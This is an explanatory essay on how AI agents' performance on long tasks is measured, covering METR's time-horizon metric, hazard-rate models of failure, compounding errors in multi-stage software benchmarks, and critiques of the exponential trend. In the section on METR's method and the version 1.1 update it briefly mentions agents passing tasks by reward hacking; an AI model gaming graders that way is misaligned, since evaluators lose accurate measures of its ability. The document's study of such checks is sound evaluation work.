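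METR uses another measure of length, the time a skilled person needs to do the task. This differs from the agent's running time, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR also wants tasks that don't split easily into independent pieces, so it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, checking 20,000 invoice lines against purchase orders isn't especially long if a thousand clerks could take twenty lines each.

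*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes the length of a task from two other things that often go by the same name: how much text a model can take in at once, and whether a system keeps information between steps or sessions. A harness can get a model with a small text window through a long task by summarising as it goes. A model with a very large window may still keep nothing from earlier sessions.

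### Compounding and the half-life of an agent

Under the earlier pⁿ formula, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never fixes a mistake has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. If the agent notices and fixes nine in ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error, and the agent has an even chance of completing about 693 steps.

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a continuous version. He borrowed the idea of a *hazard rate* from survival analysis, meaning the chance of failing in the next moment given survival so far. If the hazard is constant for each minute of human time, an agent with a 50% horizon of h completes tasks of length t with probability

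S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The agent then has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This is why an agent that can do a day's work may fail at two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday.

The model also predicts that the longest task an agent completes with probability p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times its 50% horizon, so its 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ord had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. He considered that close enough, given how noisy the data were.

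Later figures fit a constant hazard much worse. A research note from METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes and implied an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, a ratio of about 0.1. A constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours. But both horizons come from a fitted curve, and a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve. When METR refitted it as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, bringing the ratio back above 0.2. Errors in the estimated human times probably also lower the 80% horizon.

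The main alternative came from Hamilton (2026), who let the hazard change as a task goes on. He used the Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ),

where s sets the timescale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls if κ is lower and rises if it is higher. He found values between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The predicted ratio of the two horizons becomes 0.32^(1/κ), or 0.15 when κ is 0.6, which lies between the two published pairs. Hamilton's results persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up his constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026.

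The choice of curve matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while a Weibull curve with κ of 0.6 gives 37 seconds. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted seven models better and METR's own curve fitted seven others better, so we can't tell from the data which curve is right. Ord notes that the two curves' 99% horizons differ by a factor of twenty.

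### Does an agent get steadier as it goes on?

An agent's measured hazard can fall over time even if the agent doesn't become more reliable as it works, as Ord warned in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of ten hours on half of the tasks and thirty minutes on the rest. It completes 59% of one-hour tasks. If the hazard were the same for all tasks, it would complete 35% of two-hour tasks (0.59 squared). It actually completes 47%, because nearly all of its successes at that length come from the easier kind of task. The hazard appears to fall only because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so the tasks still in progress are mostly easy ones.

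Tasks differ in how reliably an agent completes them. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on each of those tasks, six runs of a task would have all had the same result only about 3% of the time.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this problem is general. In a standard model where tasks differ in difficulty, any METR-style curve whose 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Adding tasks of different lengths wouldn't distinguish these cases, but repeated runs of the same task can. If the hazard is constant, two separate runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of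 a two-hour task (47% of the time in the example above). If the pairs succeed more often, the hazard is rising.

Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs and found no model for which the evidence clearly favoured a falling hazard. For the five most capable models in METR's older data, the results suggested a rising hazard. The newer data are less clear. Three of five leading models showed a rising hazard when Zhao compared runs launched at different times, but none of ten did when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

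The test assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour, with the same spread of difficulty. METR's data never include the same task at two lengths, so nobody can check this. If the assumption is wrong, an apparent rise could come from longer tasks containing parts that are disproportionately hard for agents, rather than from problems that build up as the agent works.

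One remedy is to generate the same kind of task at many lengths, as *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did in more than 10,000 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell with length roughly as the pⁿ formula predicts. In the others, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. A half-life is therefore a reasonable first guess for such tasks, but it would not predict an abrupt failure.

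### The horizon residual

Peng and colleagues propose a more direct comparison between a whole task and its parts. An evaluator divides the task into stages, each with its own test, and prepares a checkpoint for every stage at which all the earlier work is already correct. She runs the agent from each checkpoint to estimate qᵢ, its chance of passing stage i. If every stage is necessary, the predicted chance of completing the task is the product of the qᵢ. She then lets the same agent do the whole task without help and computes the *horizon residual*,

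Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed).

If an agent completes each of four repairs in a programming task 80% of the time when it starts from that repair's checkpoint, its predicted success rate on the whole task is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. It could therefore fail more than half the time without having any special difficulty with long tasks. If it completes all four repairs only 10% of the time, it succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted, and the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

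A positive residual means the agent did worse on the whole task than predicted. A residual near zero means ordinary compounding is enough to explain the result, although the harm from earlier mistakes and the benefit from repairing them could also have cancelled out. A negative residual means the agent did better than predicted, perhaps because it fixed its errors or learned something in one stage that helped in the next.

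None of these results identifies a cause. In the four-repair example, successes could be missing because earlier edits damaged the code, a long record of commands distracted the model, or the agent lost track of its goal. Splitting the residual by stage shows where it arises. In an example from Peng and colleagues, the four repairs contribute 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, so the third would be the natural one to investigate first. But the third repair may fail because of something the agent did during the first.

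Finding the cause takes a targeted test, such as clearing the history while keeping the code the same. Records of ordinary runs can easily mislead. Peng and colleagues cite a benchmark of very long programming tasks on which agents succeeded in none of the 71 runs where the harness condensed the history partway through, but in 8.9% of the others. Condensing the history may have caused those failures, or agents may have needed it mostly when they were already doing badly.

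The residual also depends on the checkpoints. If a checkpoint includes the instruction "update the interface", the agent learns where the next problem is, which it would have to discover for itself in the whole task. The agent may also get more total time and computing when each stage is started separately. Peng and colleagues accept that two reasonable sets of checkpoints could give residuals with opposite signs, in which case they would draw no firm conclusion.

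Estimating a residual also takes many runs. With 50 attempts at each repair and 50 at the whole task, the approximate 95% interval around 1.41 runs from 0.53 to 2.29, so the true shortfall could be a factor of 1.7 to 10. On a task with twenty such repairs, the predicted success rate would be only about 1%, so even a long series of failures would reveal almost nothing about the residual.

### Agents that inherit their own work

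Two software benchmarks compare agents that start each stage from correct code with agents that must build on their own earlier code. Both report averages across stages, which helps separate compounding from other problems. If the stages didn't affect one another, adding more of them would lower the chance of completing them all but wouldn't change the average success rate per stage.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen et al., 2026) divides the development history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, such as a new feature with its supporting changes. In the continuous version, an agent keeps working on one copy of the code and receives each milestone after submitting the ones it depends on. In the separate version, the agent starts every milestone from the project's correct code. Scores were above 80% on separate milestones, but the best continuous score was Claude Opus 4.6's 38.03%.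 On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% in the separate version and 21.1% in the continuous one.

These scores give partial credit, combining the share of required new behaviour that works with a measure of how much existing behaviour the agent broke. A score of 80% on a milestone doesn't mean that the agent completes it 80% of the time, so the scores can't go directly into the formula for the horizon residual. No system fully completed more than 13.37% of the milestones in continuous work.

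As the work went on, agents kept adding working features at a fairly steady rate, but the damage to existing features accumulated. This suggests that the agents did not become generally worse at programming as their history grew. Some of the decline in the score may also come from counting a single mistake several times, since a bug that the agent never fixes can make tests fail at one milestone after another. The history even helped in the first half of a project. After an initial period of exploration, agents usually needed fewer turns than they did on the same milestones separately, because they were already familiar with the code.

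*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) used smaller stages and a cleaner comparison. It contains 100 chains of real bugs, usually three to a chain, whose repairs touch overlapping parts of the same Python project. On average, agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when someone else's correct repairs to the earlier bugs were already in place, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Also keeping the conversation from the earlier repairs made almost no difference, at 36.9%. The results for GPT-5.5 on chains of three bugs show where the loss occurs.

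| Bugs fixed by GPT-5.5 | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from correct code | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Starting from its own code | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| Own code, with the earlier conversation | 61.9% | 44.7% | 37.8% |

The top row shows that later bugs were easier when the agent started from correct code, so their difficulty can't explain the decline in the second row. The other six models showed much the same pattern. A long, confusing transcript can't explain the decline either, because the agent started a fresh conversation for each bug in the second row. The main problem must be in the code that the agent left behind.

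Jin and colleagues looked at 663 failures on second and third bugs and found that the agents had fixed 318 of those bugs from a correct start. Some of the 318 will be due to chance, because an agent can fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next, but chance can't explain the fall in the averages.

When Jin and colleagues could trace a failure to an earlier repair, the agent had done too little about nine times as often as it had done too much. In one project, the original programmers had changed five files, but the agent changed only the two mentioned in the bug report. A later test failed even though the agent's next repair was correct. It is debatable whether the agent should have known to change the other three. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that bug reports sometimes contain no hint of what later tests will require, and in such cases a good human programmer would fail too.

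The drop is surprisingly small for complete chains. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when they started each bug from correct code, and in 17.0% when they built on their own code. The first figure is in effect the prediction that Peng and colleagues ask for, so the horizon residual is only ln(0.200/0.170), or about 0.16. Jin and colleagues consider complete chains less informative because one missed bug ruins the whole chain, but the comparison helps explain the large fall in the average. An agent that has fixed everything so far does nearly as well on its own code as on the original programmers' code. Most of the loss comes in chains where the agent has already failed to fix a bug and the next repair may depend on the missing one.

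Neither figure applies to bug chains in general, because Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, could fix more than half of the bugs from a correct start. A chain of three bugs is also short, and small faults that the tests miss might do more harm over a chain of thirty. Still, the result suggests that much of what looks like deterioration over time comes from a single early failure.

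### Long passes and long failures

A long task can reveal abilities that tests of its individual steps can't, such as recovering from mistakes. Suppose an agent completes 80% of tasks with 200 dependent steps, and gets each step right 99% of the time when tested separately. If it never recovered from a mistake, it would complete only 13% of the tasks. To reach 80%, it must be recovering from about nine in ten of its mistakes, unless the separate tests were harder than the steps in the real task. Tests that start every step from a correct state can't measure this recovery, because the agent has no earlier mistakes of its own to fix.

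Long tasks also require decisions to be consistent with each other. An agent might produce twelve months of accounts that each look reasonable, but treat the firm's van as an expense in March and as an asset in September. Testing each month separately would miss this if each test gave the agent the earlier decision. A long task tests consistency only if its later steps depend on earlier ones, so renaming a hundred files would show at most that an agent can keep working.

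A failure on a long task is weaker evidence of a missing ability than a failure on a short one. In the four-repair example, an agent whose only weakness is an ordinary error rate fails 59% of the time. If a person checked each repair and let the agent try again once after a failure, it would complete all four about 85% of the time, provided the second attempts were independent of the first. Similarly, someone using an agent for a dangerous task could get much further than its overall success rate suggests if they can recognise a failed stage and restart it.

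## Measuring capability by how long a task takes people

If agents fail more often as tasks get longer, an evaluator can compare them by the task length at which they start to fail. METR does this with its time horizon, and measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Most people have some idea of what a programmer can do in two hours, so the result is easier to understand than a score of 62% on a software benchmark whose questions they haven't seen. Task length also has no maximum, so when agents master the two-hour tasks, METR can in principle add longer ones.

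Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of the time, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A graph of this trend soon became one of the most widely shared in AI. *Against the METR graph*, a critical article by Nathan Witkin in Transformer, mentions a Google DeepMind engineer who thought many people first met the argument that AI will matter a great deal through the graph.

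### From a set of tasks to a number of hours

METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Version 1.1 of its suite has 228 tasks: 66 very short ones, 157 from HCAST, and five research-engineering problems from the RE-Bench benchmark. Each task is self-contained and has an automatic scorer. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

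To get a human time for each task, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them much the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The human time is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. But for 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

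METR first tries a new model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose an agent harness and fix spurious failures. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. METR uses automatic searches and human reviewers to look for reward hacking, and the reviewers correct the score where they find it. Each run's final score is either a pass or a fail.

Next, METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to each agent's results. The curve gives the probability p that the agent succeeds on a task that takes a person time t:

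p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The fitting program finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. METR groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine counts three times as much as a task with no similar ones, rather than nine times. When t equals h, p is one half for any β, so h is the 50% horizon. The value of β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

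Two agents with the same two-hour horizon can therefore be quite different.

| Human time of the task | Success with β = 1 | Success with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 33% |
| 32 hours | 6% | 20% |

The 80% horizon is 30 minutes for the steeper agent and 7.5 minutes for the shallower one. Leading models have been closer to the shallow type. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has published horizons of about 12 hours at 50% and a little over one hour at 80%, which imply a β of about 0.6.

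The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately, and the 80% horizon is not an independent check on the 50% horizon. If an agent gets better at the hardest tasks, its curve becomes shallower, which can lower its 80% horizon even if its performance on short tasks hasn't changed. METR (2026) acknowledges this limitation.

Finally, to find the trend, METR plots each horizon against the model's release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height, and fits a straight line. For example, in version 1.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, has one of 320 minutes. That is a 5.3-fold increase, or 2.4 doublings, so the horizon doubled about every 3.7 months between those two models. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the exponential growth is observed rather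 than assumed, as Nguyen and Fithian point out.

### Whose hours they are

The hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take a person, and the agent's own speed doesn't affect its horizon. The most common mistake is to think a two-hour horizon means that the agent can work alone for two hours.

METR times contractors who start each task with little or no background in the project, so it suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a freelancer or a new hire. Someone who has maintained the same program for years might need twenty minutes. A company that compares an agent's time horizon with the working day of its most experienced engineer will therefore overrate the agent.

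The company also can't tell from this measure how much faster its engineers will work, because that depends partly on how long they take to write instructions, check the results and fix the agent's mistakes. METR says in its note on limitations that estimating a speedup would require much richer data, such as screen recordings of people at work. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, a problem large enough to need separate treatment.

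### Running out of long tasks

In January 2026, METR released version 1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, raising the total from 170 to 228, and revised another 53. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scorers, or were easy to pass by reward hacking. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31, so most of the human times for these tasks are estimates.

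Changing the tasks changed the horizons of models that had not themselves changed.

| Model | Horizon in version 1.0 (minutes) | Horizon in version 1.1 (minutes) | 95% interval in version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6 to 7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

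The estimated time horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. METR had no rigid rule for choosing the new tasks, so it thinks their distribution of difficulty is probably slightly different. The choice of tasks matters more than is apparent from these tables. GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes applies to this particular collection of tasks, and nobody has defined the wider population that the collection is supposed to represent.

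The new suite also soon ran short of tasks that the best agents couldn't do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, and to estimate it METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. Cotra counted only 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. With so few failures on long tasks, a wide range of curves fits the results about equally well.

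Small decisions about the analysis then start to affect the estimates. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours. In March 2026 it found that its fitting program included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, where there are few tasks to constrain the fit. Removing the penalty reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

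In its research note on the correction, METR also tries other reasonable choices, such as using the same β for every agent. This predicted results on held-out families of tasks better than METR's usual method, and it would put Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, would put it at 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from the five RE-Bench problems, which change the estimate by nearly five hours. Opus 4.5 had failed one of them every time, and Opus 4.6 passed it every time. This looks like contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other problems of the same type.

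All of these alternatives fall within the published interval, which reflects the interval's width more than the method's precision. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks.

Cotra's forecast shows how quickly the suite ran out of tasks long enough to measure the best models. In January 2026 she guessed that the best model would have a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought this was far too low, and guessed that it would exceed 100 hours if anyone could still measure it. She doubted that her colleagues could write new tasks fast enough.

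METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to the rest of the title, those capabilities are also becoming more difficult to measure. The update put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Longer tasks let the suite measure higher levels of capability, but they are also the hardest to time people on. Few professionals are free to spend three weeks on a test, and some who start will not finish.

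### Errors in the human times

The human times are rough even for shorter tasks. METR estimates in a research note that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four.

Random errors like these can inflate an agent's horizon. Suppose a collection contains many tasks that really take six hours, and METR has recorded a few of them as eighteen. An agent that completes those few will get credit for eighteen-hour tasks. To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more noise to the human times, measured how far the horizons moved, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR puts little weight on the exact number, since it can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A cruder check, which treats every task longer than eight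 hours as taking exactly eight, lowers recent horizons by only 10–15%.

Ignoring failed attempts causes an error in the opposite direction. Suppose two people finish a task in 3 and 5 hours and a third gives up after 8. METR's method takes the geometric mean of the two successful times, which is √15, or about 3.9 hours. But the third person would have needed at least 8 hours, so the geometric mean for all three is at least 4.9. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that accounting for failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%.

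ErnestScribbler also considered a systematic error, in which METR's contractors are all slower, or all faster, than the people we have in mind. If that error is as large as the typical difference between two people, it shifts the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the reported horizon is ten hours, the actual one could then be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too. On a logarithmic scale, this moves every point up or down by the same amount, so the slope of the line, and therefore the doubling time, stays the same. METR used the same reasoning in 2025 when it argued that even a tenfold error would change the date at which agents reach a given horizon by only about two years.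 With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a tenfold error would now change that date by one year, and a 2.3-fold error by about four months.

This defence fails if the error grows or shrinks with task length. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people. Suppose an ordinary engineer would need 20 hours for tasks these people finish in 10, while the ten-minute tasks are timed correctly. The measured progress from ten minutes to 10 hours (5.9 doublings) would then really be progress from ten minutes to 20 hours (6.9 doublings), so the true doubling time would be about 14% shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data about who attempted which task, and asked METR to release it.

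### Human time and difficulty for an AI

Even if human times were measured perfectly, the tasks that take people longest would not necessarily be the hardest for an AI. A person may take an hour to type a long table that a model produces in seconds, but may see at a glance that a diagram is upside down when a model might miss it. METR's research note calls human time a very imperfect proxy for difficulty.

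On METR's software tasks, though, the time a task takes people strongly predicted whether a model would succeed, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025). Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, confirmed this for 26 models on the 228 tasks of version 1.1, but found that the relationship varies with task length.

In its formula, METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that assumption with a curve that can be steep over some ranges of human time and flat over others. They used item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing for estimating each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the same table of results. They estimated a difficulty for each task, which depended partly on its human time, partly on its family and partly on features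 specific to that task.

The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Moving a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore requires a much smaller improvement than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's graph.

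This may also help explain why the two versions of METR's suite give such different horizons for GPT-4. In the flat region, a small change in measured success corresponds to a large change in human time, so replacing a few tasks can easily move a horizon from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

To check that the flexible curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian used it to predict results for families of tasks that they had left out of the fit. Its predictions were better than the straight line's on all twelve measures they used. Most of the improvement comes from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two curves are nearly the same, so the result changes the estimates for 2023 and 2024 much more than the latest ones.

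The same analysis also gives each model an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. After Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these scores to fit METR's graph, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the improved horizons did. So METR's graph works well as a general index of ability on these tasks, but its values are less accurate as numbers of minutes, at least in the flat region.

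Nguyen and Fithian make some important assumptions, including that the tasks represent real work and that human time means the same thing from one task to another. They also warn that the curve could bend again, so the straight stretch up to 30 hours may not continue to 300.

Cotra gives a reason to expect the trend in time horizons to bend upward. One person has to debug a failing test from start to finish, because each action depends on what the last one revealed. But a month-long project usually benefits from a written plan and can be divided into parts that several people work on at once. Projects that take years nearly always consist of many shorter ones. If most long work can be divided this way, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning and others carrying out the pieces. Its horizon would then rise sharply without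 a comparable improvement in the underlying model.

Cotra doubts that this would work completely. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. One of her colleagues suggested measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, which would exclude any time a task takes only because one person is doing it. Many month-long software projects would be considerably shorter by that measure, but a proof that one mathematician has to struggle with for a year might still take a year.

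### Whether capability is growing exponentially

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that there is no scale for capability like the one for temperature, where a rise of one degree is the same increase wherever it starts. Anyone who says that a new model was a big leap, or that progress is exponential, needs such a scale. Benchmarks can usually rank models, but a small gain in score may correspond to an enormous gain in what the model can do, or to almost none.

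Measuring tasks in hours doesn't solve this problem. An hour is always the same length, but equal increases in time needn't be equal increases in capability. METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of human time, and the share of them that leading models complete has risen at a roughly steady rate. The same results therefore form a straight line when plotted as the share of tasks completed and an exponential when plotted as the time horizon. We can't determine from the data which of the two measures capability. Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty scale doesn't settle the matter either, because treating equal changes in the log odds of success as equal steps is also a choice.

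Lewis is right that the graph can't justify claims like "AI is twice as capable as it was four months ago". The objection matters less for forecasts of the horizon itself. A company that wants to know when agents will have a 50% chance of completing 40-hour tasks like METR's needs a reliable trend in hours, but doesn't have to decide how much capability an hour represents.

The trend may not be reliable enough for forecasting. METR compared several curves on its March 2025 data and found that an exponential fitted far better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It also rejected curves that level off, since it had seen no sign of growth slowing. But Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to the version 1.1 data and found that they matched past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A small error in the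 doubling time also changes the forecast a lot. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 100-fold, while one that doubles every 4.3 months (the rate since 2023 in version 1.1) grows about 48-fold.

The doubling time also depends on the success rate required. People fail at METR's tasks too, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% with the human success rate, and measures the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than the people who tried them. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period. The comparison is natural, but its result is fragile because the new horizon is the point where the model's success curve crosses the human one. As the two curves become equally steep, a slight improvement in the model can move that point towards infinity.

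METR responds to doubts about its choice of tasks mainly by pointing to similar exponential trends in other domains, which it describes in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). In the comments on his Transformer article, Witkin argues that these trends aren't independent support because the other benchmarks have the same faults. He says that they often rely on guessed human times, that their tasks are unrealistic too, and that AI companies train their models hard for all of them. He has a point about the guesses. METR itself calls the data for many of these benchmarks less robust than its own and advises treating any single result as noisy. But wrong human times alone wouldn't produce a steady exponential in one field after another, because a constant error doesn't change the slope of the trend. Training for the tests could produce that pattern, since it would raise scores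 everywhere at once.

Extrapolated horizons have also been much longer than those AI companies see in their own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR-style hours instead of using horizons measured by METR. The gap could come from this conversion, from extending the trend past the longest tasks METR had tested, or from the difference between tidy tests and everyday work at an AI company.

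## Realistic: what laboratory tasks leave out

So far, the agent doing the firm's accounts has had a complete folder and a clear request. In a real firm, the owner is more likely to say, "Can you sort the books out before I see the bank on Thursday?" The agent then has to work out whether she wants formal accounts or a two-page summary. Half the receipts are in a former employee's email, and the only person who knows why the firm paid a roofer $4,000 in May is on holiday. The agent has to enter the figures into a ten-year-old system in which "Misc 2" means vehicle repairs. The owner likes to see her two largest customers listed separately, but nobody has written this down. The tax office may not query a mistake for eighteen months, and the agent can't take back wrong figures once it has sent them to the bank.

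Laboratory tasks leave most of this out on purpose. METR specifies its tasks fully so that they are fair to both people and agents, and it describes them as much "cleaner" than paid work. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, and that sometimes it isn't clear what needs doing.

These omissions wouldn't matter much if the complications slowed agents and people equally. A job that takes a person three hours because the receipts are missing would then be about as hard for an agent as any other three-hour job. METR tested a similar idea in 2025.

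### Counting the mess

In their paper introducing the time horizon, Kwa, West and colleagues scored METR's longer tasks for "messiness". A task got one point for each of 16 features that might make real work harder than a test, such as a limited resource, a need to coordinate with others in real time, or a mistake that can't be undone. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

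Agents did worse on the messier tasks than predicted from how long those tasks took people. But over the years, agents improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the collection. If that pattern holds, agents will reach a given length of task later when the tasks are messy, but they will still reach it. For example, if an agent's horizon on messy tasks is an eighth of its horizon on clean ones, and both double every 3.6 months, agents would manage messy tasks of any given length about 11 months after clean ones.

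But the evidence for a constant delay comes from a narrow range of messiness. The tasks average 3.2, so even the messier half is still fairly tidy, and extending the result to a research paper is a large extrapolation. The score also gives every feature the same weight. A limited budget and a colleague who changes her mind each add one point, even though an agent might cope easily with the first and badly with the second.

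### Precise enough to grade, precise enough to train on

The need to grade tasks limits how messy they can be. The entry rules for Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work that Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) developed with more than 250 industry experts, would exclude the task "Design an RPG game with monsters" because it has no objectively checkable target. They would allow a task to reproduce an existing game in a particular program, because software can compare the maps, characters and events with the original.

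Both tasks involve making a game, and the second may well take longer. But changing the task to copying a game, which made it gradable, also removed much of the judgment. Someone copying a game doesn't have to decide what would be fun, notice when an idea isn't working, or judge when the game is finished, as a designer starting from nothing does.

It also made the task easy to train on, since reinforcement learning needs only tasks and a grader. Kapoor and colleagues note that some popular platforms for running benchmarks also serve for training. A model's scores on clean tasks can then improve more than its work in an office does.

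Sun and colleagues accept that developers train towards benchmarks, and see this as a reason to build better ones. They argue that once a field has a widely used test that software can verify, progress tends to speed up and products often follow. They would like this to happen in finance, law and manufacturing. The disagreement is about how far the training carries over. A gradable task such as reproducing games is a good enough substitute for designing them only if training on it also makes models better at design. Otherwise, models will pass the benchmark but still not do the original job.

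One solution is to keep the subjective task and write down what a good result looks like. Chandwani and Gupta (2026), in *Beyond Binary Correctness*, tried this with two kinds of office work: turning a designer's files into a working website and making lessons from source documents. They had models grade the results against a rubric, and compared rubrics written by experts with those written by a model.

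They measured how well the judges agreed using κ (kappa), which corrects for agreement by chance. If the judges agree on a share *a* of cases and would agree on a share *c* by luck,

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c).

The judges' agreement score was 0.60 with the experts' rubrics and 0.46 with the model's. If they would agree half the time by chance, those scores mean they agreed 80% and 73% of the time. So the experts' knowledge of the field made the grading more consistent, though judges who agree can still make the same mistake. As a separate check, Chandwani and Gupta had people choose between pairs of results, and those choices separated the top systems in the same way.

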